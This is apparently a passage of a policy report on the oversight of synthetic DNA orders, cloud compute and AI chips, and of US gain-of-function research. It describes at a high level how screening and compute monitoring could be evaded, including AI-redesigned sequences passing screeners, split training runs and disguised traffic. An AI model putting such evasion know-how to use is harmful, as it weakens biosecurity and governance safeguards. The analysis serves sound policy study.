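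NSTM-6 replaces the supplier's own declaration with outside tests. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must put orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that decides what belongs on it. It will test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks (red-teaming). The policy comes into force in stages over 340 days and applies in full from October 2027.

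The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesisers. NSTM-6 goes further by requiring the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use on conditions that NIST has checked. This gives an outside party a say over what a laboratory prints on its own machine, including designs it may have bought the machine to keep private.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will probably police purchases strictly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects biosafety officers, who oversee laboratory safety, to have much more work.

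Comments from Esvelt and several other experts appeared in the journal *Science* and then in Wang (王, 2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the new rules. Esvelt welcomed the policy and said it would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some key wording vague and doubted that the 50-nucleotide minimum was low enough. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do in little time without guaranteed funding.

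That worry seems well founded. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full time on the security of DNA synthesis. If NIST verifies screeners slowly, honest suppliers could wait a long time for the certification their customers' grants depend on.

### The customers whom NSTM-6 does not reach

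NSTM-6 applies only to people who take federal research money, which a would-be attacker is unlikely to seek. It leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Trump's 2025 executive order aimed to extend screening to this work, but the policy only encourages suppliers to screen all orders.

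The rules will give some protection beyond the orders they cover. A supplier that sells to both covered and private buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative says nothing obliges it to. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the rules also apply only to newly sold synthesisers. Machines already in laboratories can still be misused, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

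Closing these gaps would take legislation. The main proposal in the Senate is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026 (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States.

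| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases or sales it covers | Purchases with federal life sciences funding | Purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | All sales to people in the United States |
| Minimum length | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned for October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Leaves this to Commerce |
| Proof of screening | The supplier's own declaration | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits and red-teaming at random intervals |
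| Reports on customers | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders; suppliers report unresolved concerns | No such duty in the text |
| Keeping records | Required | At least eight years | No period in the text |
| Main penalty | Loss of eligibility for funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |

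The bill would mainly penalise suppliers, whereas NSTM-6 works through the customer, who can lose a grant by buying from the wrong firm. Penalising the supplier makes more sense, since a biologist has no good way to judge whether a company's screening software works.

S. 3741 also contains some protection for customers' data. Suppliers cannot see each other's orders, so a dangerous order that someone divides among several of them may look harmless to each. The bill would have suppliers send information about possible sequences of concern to a central, privacy-preserving mechanism that could spot such split orders. The Commerce Department or an independent organisation could run it. The bill would exempt customer information in these submissions from release under the freedom of information law. The exemption would keep the information from competitors and journalists but would not by itself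 stop another government agency from asking for it.

In the House, PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records a bipartisan bill on the security of DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither this bill nor the Senate's S. 3741 had become law by November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for Congress to merge them early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors would have to introduce the combined text as a new bill. The Initiative also wants the law to cover sales to foreign customers. As drafted, S. 3741 would not cover an American firm that sold only abroad.

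California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but prefers a national law, since customers could easily avoid one state's rules by ordering from elsewhere. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* also argues for covering the whole market, as does a June 2026 open letter in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

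Britain has so far relied on guidance. The science department advises suppliers to take the same steps as the American rules require, verifying every customer's identity and then looking into the legitimacy and purpose of anyone who orders a sequence of concern. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) compare the US plans with initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. They suggest that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer the regulator. That is a real risk when the largest suppliers are asking for the law and can most easily afford to comply with it.

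### What the measurements show

Screening appears more widespread when measured by production capacity than by number of suppliers. The industry consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* concludes that the remaining 20% went unscreened. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify.

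Both figures can be true, because the 2017 figure measures capacity, most of which belongs to big firms, while the newer one counts companies of every size. Both are also imprecise, because a supplier may screen without belonging to the consortium or without announcing it. For security, the count of companies is probably more worrying, because an attacker needs only one willing seller of any size.

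Zakaria and colleagues say that many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so its choices will matter at least as much as further American rules.

There is less evidence on how accurate screening is. *Safety by design*, written when no country yet required screening by law, noted that benchmarks for the performance of screening software were not widely available. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a later study, from October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned sequences got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had released fixes before the study was published.

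AI-designed sequences will be a recurring problem for DNA screening, because most systems look for similarity to known threats, and AI can help design a sequence that does the same job as a known threat without resembling it. Judging sequences by function should help, but this requires knowing which sequences do harm, which is hard to tell for a new design. Regularly updating and testing screening systems seems more important than any single pass mark.

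The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants legitimate customers to still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. It also wants to make it hard for an attacker to tell which supplier might let an order through.

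This last aim fits poorly with NSTM-6. Scientists need to know which suppliers hold a certificate, and anyone who knows that can work out which ones don't. Secrecy about test results also makes it harder for the public to learn how often screening goes wrong. Critics have good reason to ask for at least the industry-wide rate of false positives and length of delays, which could be published without naming the suppliers that failed a test.

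### Who bears the cost

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who buy gene-length DNA (more than 200 letters). If that is an average over all orders and 5% of them raise a flag, it allows only £19 per flag, which would not pay for several hours of an expert's time. Either flags are rarer or quicker to settle than the estimates in *Practical Questions*, or the two sources' figures cover different work.

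*Screening State of Play* reports on interviews with suppliers. Three industry consortium members with their own databases did not think screening was too costly. The other established members noticed the cost, and a few said most of it was the time people spent reviewing flags. Many still thought the cost was reasonable given the possible consequences of making a dangerous sequence.

Companies that screened down to 50 nucleotides were no more dissatisfied than those that screened only down to 200. But the companies using the stricter standard had chosen it before the government recommended it, so their answers may understate the burden on firms that now have to adopt it.

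Small suppliers have thinner margins and fewer staff to share the work. *Practical Questions* predicts that some will lose business when they pass the cost on. Seven of the organisations interviewed already passed on at least part of the cost of screening or of import and export procedures. A university with a large biosafety office can absorb a small surcharge and a week's delay, but for a start-up with three employees and one experiment to show its investors, the delay could be a bigger problem than the surcharge.

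Community biologists, who work in shared or home laboratories, can order harmless DNA like anyone else once they have shown who they are. If the software flags an order, however, they have no university department to vouch for them. The consortium's older protocol also did not allow individuals to buy genes from regulated pathogens. Few community biologists need such genes, but if the software flags a harmless gene by mistake, an amateur may struggle to correct an error that a professor could easily resolve by email.

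S. 3741 could widen this difference by letting suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work. This is sensible because it would reduce the number of pointless questions. The bill's exemption from customer screening for clearly harmless sequences would help outsiders more, because it depends on the sequence, not the buyer.

Foreign scientists may face closer checks than Americans who order the same gene. The 2024 framework used a separate list, based on export controls, for international orders. *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create biothreats* (Science|Business) had already raised the prospect of stricter vetting for scientists worldwide. A supplier in Boston can easily look up an American university but may know nothing about a respectable institute in Accra. If it refuses whatever it cannot quickly verify,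 good scientists in poorer countries will lose access, and some will turn to suppliers that don't check their customers. The *Hindustan Times* article proposes that India offer the upkeep of screening as an affordable service to laboratories across the Global South, which might ease both problems.

Firms with secret designs already have to show their sequences to a supplier, but screening increases the number of people and organisations that might see them. A human reviewer may study a flagged design, an outside screener may process it, and a record may stay in an archive for eight years. Encryption can hide the sequence during the automatic check, but someone still has to examine it if the check flags it.

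The industry can reply that screening is among the least restrictive ways to make DNA harder to misuse. It does not require researchers to get permission to study a virus or the government to inspect laboratories. The great majority of orders pass without question, and customers usually receive the genes in the rest eventually. The alternatives include banning whole lines of research, licensing every user or confining synthesis to a few approved sites. A rule that binds every supplier would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of those that already screen. *Safety by design* noted that the price of DNA had fallen while the cost of screening had not.

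Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but calls it one tool among many. Scientists can alter pathogens without synthesising them from scratch, so she would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that work whatever the source of an outbreak. Her argument implies a limit on how much burden screening can justify, because screening blocks only some of the routes to a dangerous pathogen.

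The industry's reply is convincing on the whole as a defence of screening, but less so as a defence of what happens to the data afterwards. Screening takes a few seconds of software and an occasional phone call, which is a small burden if it stops even a small share of attempts to build a pandemic virus. But a company can refuse a dangerous order without keeping a file on a vaccine researcher for eight years, or reporting her to the FBI before anyone has asked her what the gene is for. Supporters of these practices need separate arguments, such as the value of old records in tracing an attack. Those arguments are much stronger for orders that a reviewer could not clear than for orders that turned out to be harmless.

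Customers also need a way to correct mistakes. S. 3741 offers suppliers technical help with ambiguous results and a grace period if they fail an audit. But it gives customers no right to an explanation or an appeal when a supplier wrongly refuses their order.

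## Monitoring computing power through cloud companies and chips

A DNA supplier can read the sequence it is about to make, but a cloud provider usually can't see what its customers' code does. The provider does know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which is enough to find the few organisations able to train the largest AI models. Proposals to monitor compute mostly build on this.

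### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim point out that these chips are scarce, so customers must request them in advance. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and few companies can fill them. Those companies bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert the bill into a rough number of operations.

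Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but manages only 40% of that in practice because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The start-up's model would be well over the European threshold and at about a third of the American one.

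The table applies the same chip speed and 40% utilisation to other jobs.

| Chips | Days | Operations | What the total corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 10^23 | The lower threshold in Biden's order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 750 | 100 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 100 days' use of the capacity that triggers a US export rule of November 2026 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 10^25 | The EU threshold |
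| 10,000 | 100 | 3.5 × 10^25 | The start-up's run |
| 29,000 | 100 | 10^26 | The general threshold in Biden's order |

The provider's estimate would be less exact, because the provider knows the chip-hours but may have to guess the utilisation. Even at full speed, the start-up's chips could perform only 8.6 × 10^25 operations, so the provider could rule out a run above 10^26 without knowing anything else about the job.

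The European threshold is harder to apply from a bill. Egan and Heim note that developers also pay for trial runs and corrections, so their total use can be two to four times the compute of the training run itself. If that holds for the start-up, its final run took between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and only the start-up knows whether it exceeded the threshold. An outside estimate above the threshold is therefore a good reason to question the customer, but poor proof of a violation.

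Cases this close to the threshold may be rare. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They suggested initially setting it at about the level used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. It would have reason to lower the threshold if algorithms became more efficient, or to raise it if society became better able to cope with powerful AI.

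### From the first order to a closed account

A year after Egan and Heim's proposal, Heim and colleagues worked out more of the technical details. Under these proposals, the start-up's order would go through about five steps.

**Identity.** The start-up would give the provider proof of incorporation and a list of its directors and board members. The provider would also record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key staff and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would then check this information against official registers and sanctions lists. Most companies have already given their bank the same information, so the extra work should be small.

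Egan and Heim argue that providers can control cloud access without a privacy trade-off, because they already hold the usage data. This is fair for the customer's code, which stays private, but less so for the people named in the provider's customer records. For example, the provider would hold the home address of an early investor who may never have seen the model.

**Usage records.** A customer can start small and keep adding chips, so Egan and Heim want providers to track each customer's total computing use and set warnings, for instance at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25, the start-up would trigger the first warning after about two weeks and the second after 23 days. It would reach the threshold on day 29, and the provider would cut off access if the identity checks were still incomplete.

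**Type of work.** The provider would next try to tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one for users (inference). Heim and colleagues think this is probably possible for large jobs.

Training and inference tend to look different from outside. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular for weeks. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load often rises and falls with users' daily routines. The order is also a clue, because a customer who insists on fast connections between all 10,000 chips is probably planning to train a model.

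These signs can be misleading. Large scientific simulations also keep thousands of connected chips busy. Developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is a form of inference. A customer who knows what the provider looks for could also disguise the traffic, though this would slow the work somewhat. Egan and Heim were cautious about this step in 2023 and left the study of traffic patterns to later research. Heim and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024 but listed evasion as an open problem.

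The cloud provider would not see the training data or any safety tests. Confidential computing prevents direct inspection because it hides data from the provider even during processing. But Heim and colleagues hope customers could one day use it to prove facts about the training data and safety tests without revealing anything else.

Even the limited data has commercial value. Some of the largest cloud companies develop their own AI models or partner closely with firms that do, such as Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A start-up that rents from one of them may reveal to a competitor when its next big training run begins. It already takes that risk as a customer, but a legal duty to classify its work would give the provider a reason to look more closely. A rule could at least forbid the provider's AI teams from seeing the classifications.

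Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, but detailed records only for an investigation or court case. If the start-up declared that it was training several small models, the provider would check this claim against its own records and report any serious mismatch to the regulator. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work.

Egan and Heim go further, proposing that providers report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Some of their criteria are specific, such as being on a sanctions list. Others, such as large data flows to or from a country of concern or a director's current affiliation with a research institution there, would catch many harmless customers. A medical AI company whose chief scientist also holds a post in Shanghai could meet both. Their list of duties includes no step for telling customers about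 a report or letting them respond.

**Suspension.** A cloud provider controls the hardware and can close an account at once, whereas exported chips are hard to recall. This is one reason Egan and Heim prefer controlling cloud access to controlling chip sales. Heim and colleagues also describe milder responses, such as slowing a job, reducing the number of chips or stopping one workload during an inquiry.

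Speed is useful if the customer is dangerous, but it also makes a mistake more damaging. The start-up has committed most of its money to one run and may lose its place in the queue for chips, so a successful appeal three months later might come too late. A short pause with a fixed deadline for a decision would protect the start-up better than a right to sue afterwards.

Heim and colleagues see compute providers as a first line of detection because regulators otherwise have to rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves, but nobody yet knows how accurate the providers' detection would be.

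### The draft rule of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make part of this law, based on two presidential orders. President Trump had ordered the department in January 2021 to make American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as a defence against hackers. President Biden's AI order added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

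The personal data covered by the draft, such as payment details and internet addresses, was fairly ordinary for a know-your-customer rule, but the draft applied more widely than Egan and Heim had wanted. They had suggested light checks on all accounts and thorough ones only near the compute threshold. The draft would have required identity checks on foreign customers with accounts of any size, so the records would have included someone abroad who rented a single server for a website as well as a company with 10,000 chips.

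The duty to report AI training had a different weakness. It applied to large models that someone could use for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or producing disinformation, and almost any capable language model can help with these. Before training ends, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, and a provider that can't see the code is badly placed to guess. The draft left Commerce to set the technical conditions later. A nervous provider would probably have reported every large job, since it could be penalized for missing a report but not for filing an unnecessary one.

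Another objection to the identity checks concerns human rights. A journalist or dissident may rent an American server because the authorities at home cannot see who is paying for it. Compulsory customer records could leak, and a repressive government could cite the American rule to justify a similar one. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may tell the US government about their customers, raised a separate legal question.

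Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with looser rules, so that American firms would lose business and the government would see less. They therefore recommended persuading allies to adopt similar checks.

Supporters can reply that hackers also value anonymous servers, and that banks have verified their customers for decades without destroying the financial system. This is a good argument for verifying a customer who spends $50 million, but verifying people who spend $10 a month means collecting a very large amount of personal data for a small gain. An exemption for small accounts would have removed most of the problem.

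The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This removed the basis for the training reports but left in place Trump's own 2021 order, on which the identity checks were based. The Commerce Department has since imposed customer checks on AI compute by other means.

### The export rule of November 2026

American export law had long restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it was much less clear about renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to serve them.

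The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

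A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Under the earlier assumptions, training on 750 chips would take more than a year to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach the one in Biden's order.

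The comparison is imperfect because the new rule counts available capacity, regardless of how long anyone uses it. But it shows how far the rule has moved from the safety proposals. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips to run a customer service chatbot, but not an American company that trains the world's most capable model in Texas. It excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

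Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy new chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. The exporter therefore receives information about customers it has never dealt with.

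If the data centre takes on a Chinese customer above the limit after delivery, it must get a licence, even for chips it already has. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, their parent companies, the destination and the number of chips. Most of this is business information, but tracing who owns a company can reveal the names of individuals.

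Lawyers have questioned whether the bureau has the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the firm's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the bureau now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If that reading stands, firms that relied on the older advice may have broken the law without knowing it. A monitoring power is hard to limit when the agency using it can also reinterpret what it covered in the past.

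The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days and that officials never enforced. Identity checks and record-keeping have thus survived from the early proposals, but mainly as a way to keep compute from foreign rivals. American law has made much less progress toward using them to oversee dangerous domestic training runs.

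### Checking where a chip is

Monitoring through cloud companies doesn't help with a chip that someone has smuggled to an unknown building. One remedy is to verify the chip's approximate location by measuring how long a signal takes to travel to and from it.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

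Slow equipment, a winding cable or a delay added by a smuggler can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, because the smuggler cannot make light in the fibre go faster. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The same result from a server in Bangkok would prove less, because the southern edge of China's Yunnan province is within 1,000 kilometres of the city. The inspector would need a stricter time limit or a second server. A slow reply could also come from either a smuggled chip or a congested network, so someone has to investigate before accusing the owner. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a cheap device near the server, which then replies in the chip's place.

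A chip's rough location is among the less intrusive pieces of information a government could ask for, because it shows which region the chip is in but not what the chip computes. The risk to privacy grows if the same channel could also carry usage data or commands to shut the chip down, so the design as well as the law needs to limit what the channel carries.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require some check of this kind on advanced chips sent abroad. Its supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee found the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, and that three people were criminally charged over a scheme involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

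The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softened version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, and that some existing business practices could satisfy it. It also reports that the commerce secretary could waive parts of the bill to protect American competitiveness. The Commerce Department could choose among methods that include signal checks and on-site inspections.

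*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, makes a good practical criticism of the inspections. The committee's text calls for "periodic" visits, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Random visits would catch more but would also disrupt honest data centres more.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the package. The expected text would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

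### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has opposed building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden access route or "kill switch" would create a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. The concern is reasonable, because an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could disable thousands of chips in a hospital's or bank's data centre, and a hardware fault may be impossible to repair after sale.

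It applies much less to location checks. A chip can respond to a timed query without accepting outside commands, and the committee's version of the bill did not require remote shutdown. People can therefore support location checks and still oppose remote shutdown.

The industry also doubted that location checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could carry out such checks. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

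The company's later conduct makes his account more believable. Eastland reports that Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically infeasible, though it doesn't prove that the system can resist a determined smuggler.

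It also leaves a private company running a monitoring system that its customers must accept, before Congress has set any rules for the data. Congress could specify by law who may see the location data and how long Nvidia may keep it, whereas Nvidia can change the conditions in its sales contracts whenever it wants to or a government pressures it to.

### What compute monitoring misses

**Small models.** Some dangerous models need little compute. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but deliberately leave them out because a threshold low enough to catch every AI model would collect too much information to be useful. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. As the table shows, 100 chips can reach that in a month. Universities and drug companies can rent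 that many for ordinary research, so monitoring at this level would record many more harmless scientists.

Suppose better algorithms halve every year the compute needed to train the same model. After two years, the start-up could repeat its 3.5 × 10^25-operation run with about 0.9 × 10^25 operations and fall below the European threshold. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to monitor more and more customers.

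Supporters have a reasonable answer to both problems. New capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so monitoring those models gives the government early notice before cheaper ones can do the same things. The value of that notice depends on what officials do with it, and if they only file the reports, the loss of privacy brings very little benefit.

The start-up could split its training run by renting 2,000 chips from each of five providers. Each provider would see about 7 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, while the total stayed the same. Similarly, when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers divided their money into smaller amounts.

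Splitting a training run between providers is harder than splitting a sum of cash, because the chips have to exchange so much data. Developers prefer one large, connected cluster, which limits the problem for now, but splitting will become more common if engineers learn to train well over slower connections. Providers could detect split runs by comparing records, but Egan and Heim note that antitrust law may restrict this. A shared record would also show more about each customer than any one provider knows. Cryptographic matching could let providers reveal less to each other.

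The scheme would not reliably cover all chips. Developers that own their data centres would have to keep records on themselves, and they have an incentive to interpret those records in their own favour. Governments can exempt their own projects, and China can build data centres with its own chips.

Smuggling adds to the gap. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from export violations. Egan and Heim had similarly suggested rewarding employees who reported suspected breaches of a cloud scheme. Informants may find hidden chips that no cloud record would show, but rewards also encourage some mistaken or malicious accusations.

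**Misuse of finished models.** Training a model can take 10,000 chips, but using it to write malware or plan an attack may take only a few. Someone who downloads the model can run it on their own hardware, without a cloud provider. If they use it through an AI company's website instead, they appear in that company's records, but among millions of ordinary users. Egan and Heim's scheme covers developing models and leaves their later use to other safeguards. Heim and colleagues write that a provider that wanted to block a particular model from its servers would currently have to look at the customer's code or data to find it.

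## Government review of high-risk biology research

Scientists must explain the purpose of an experiment in a grant proposal before the work begins, so reviewers don't have to infer it from purchases, as DNA suppliers and cloud providers do. Reviewers can therefore stop a dangerous project that needs only ordinary materials, but they have to judge the danger of a result nobody has seen yet.

The main American rules are in the US Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dated 20 July 2026. In *Announcement* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, the agency's director describes the policy as the first explicit ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research".

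### What the ban covers

Gain-of-function research alters a germ or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

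The U.S. Government defines the dangerous kind in two parts. The research must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
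4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that cripples the health system and trade losses in an important farm product. Dangerous information can also count.

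A project that meets both parts of the definition cannot get federal money. A project that only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes is still eligible if reviewers conclude that it does not meet the full definition. "Could potentially" means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The policy attaches no percentages to these terms. If a panel estimates that an altered virus has a 10% chance of infecting human cells, that chance is surely non-trivial, but people could argue at length about whether it is substantial. The answer determines whether the project goes to review or loses its funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* advises universities to prepare defensible procedures for making this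 distinction.

### From proposal to laboratory

Suppose a university virologist wants to alter a bat virus to find out which mutations would let it infect human cells. Before applying for a federal grant, she must decide whether the project falls into either category and attest to her answer in writing.

She decides that it might. Her university's review committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write a first analysis of the risks and benefits, and a designated university official certifies that the application is truthful.

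If the funding agency is interested, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it is no longer dangerous, rather than argue that the danger is justified. She might, for example, put the mutated surface protein on a harmless particle that can enter a cell but cannot reproduce. The plan can also cover computer security, access to the laboratory and what she tells journals before submitting a paper.

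The agency sends all this to a single national review body, whose members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days if officials request a fast review for a declared emergency or a critical security need. The agency then makes the final decision.

If she gets the grant, the university committee checks her work at least once a year. She must also halt the research herself if the risk grows. This continuing duty matters because biology experiments often have unexpected results. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

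A scientist who attests that a project is harmless avoids most of these steps. The funding agency checks the attestations for mistakes, and the national body may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. At 25%, someone who made one false declaration a year would have a 76% chance of being audited at least once within five years (1 − 0.75^5). But the policy sets no minimum rate, so the chance could be much lower.

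Dishonest recipients risk a five-year funding ban and a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The government normally has to prove that a false statement was material to its decision to pay, but grant recipients must now agree in advance that compliance with the policy is material. An honest mistake can lead to the funding ban but is not enough for liability under the Act.

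### Lists of pathogens and tests of consequences

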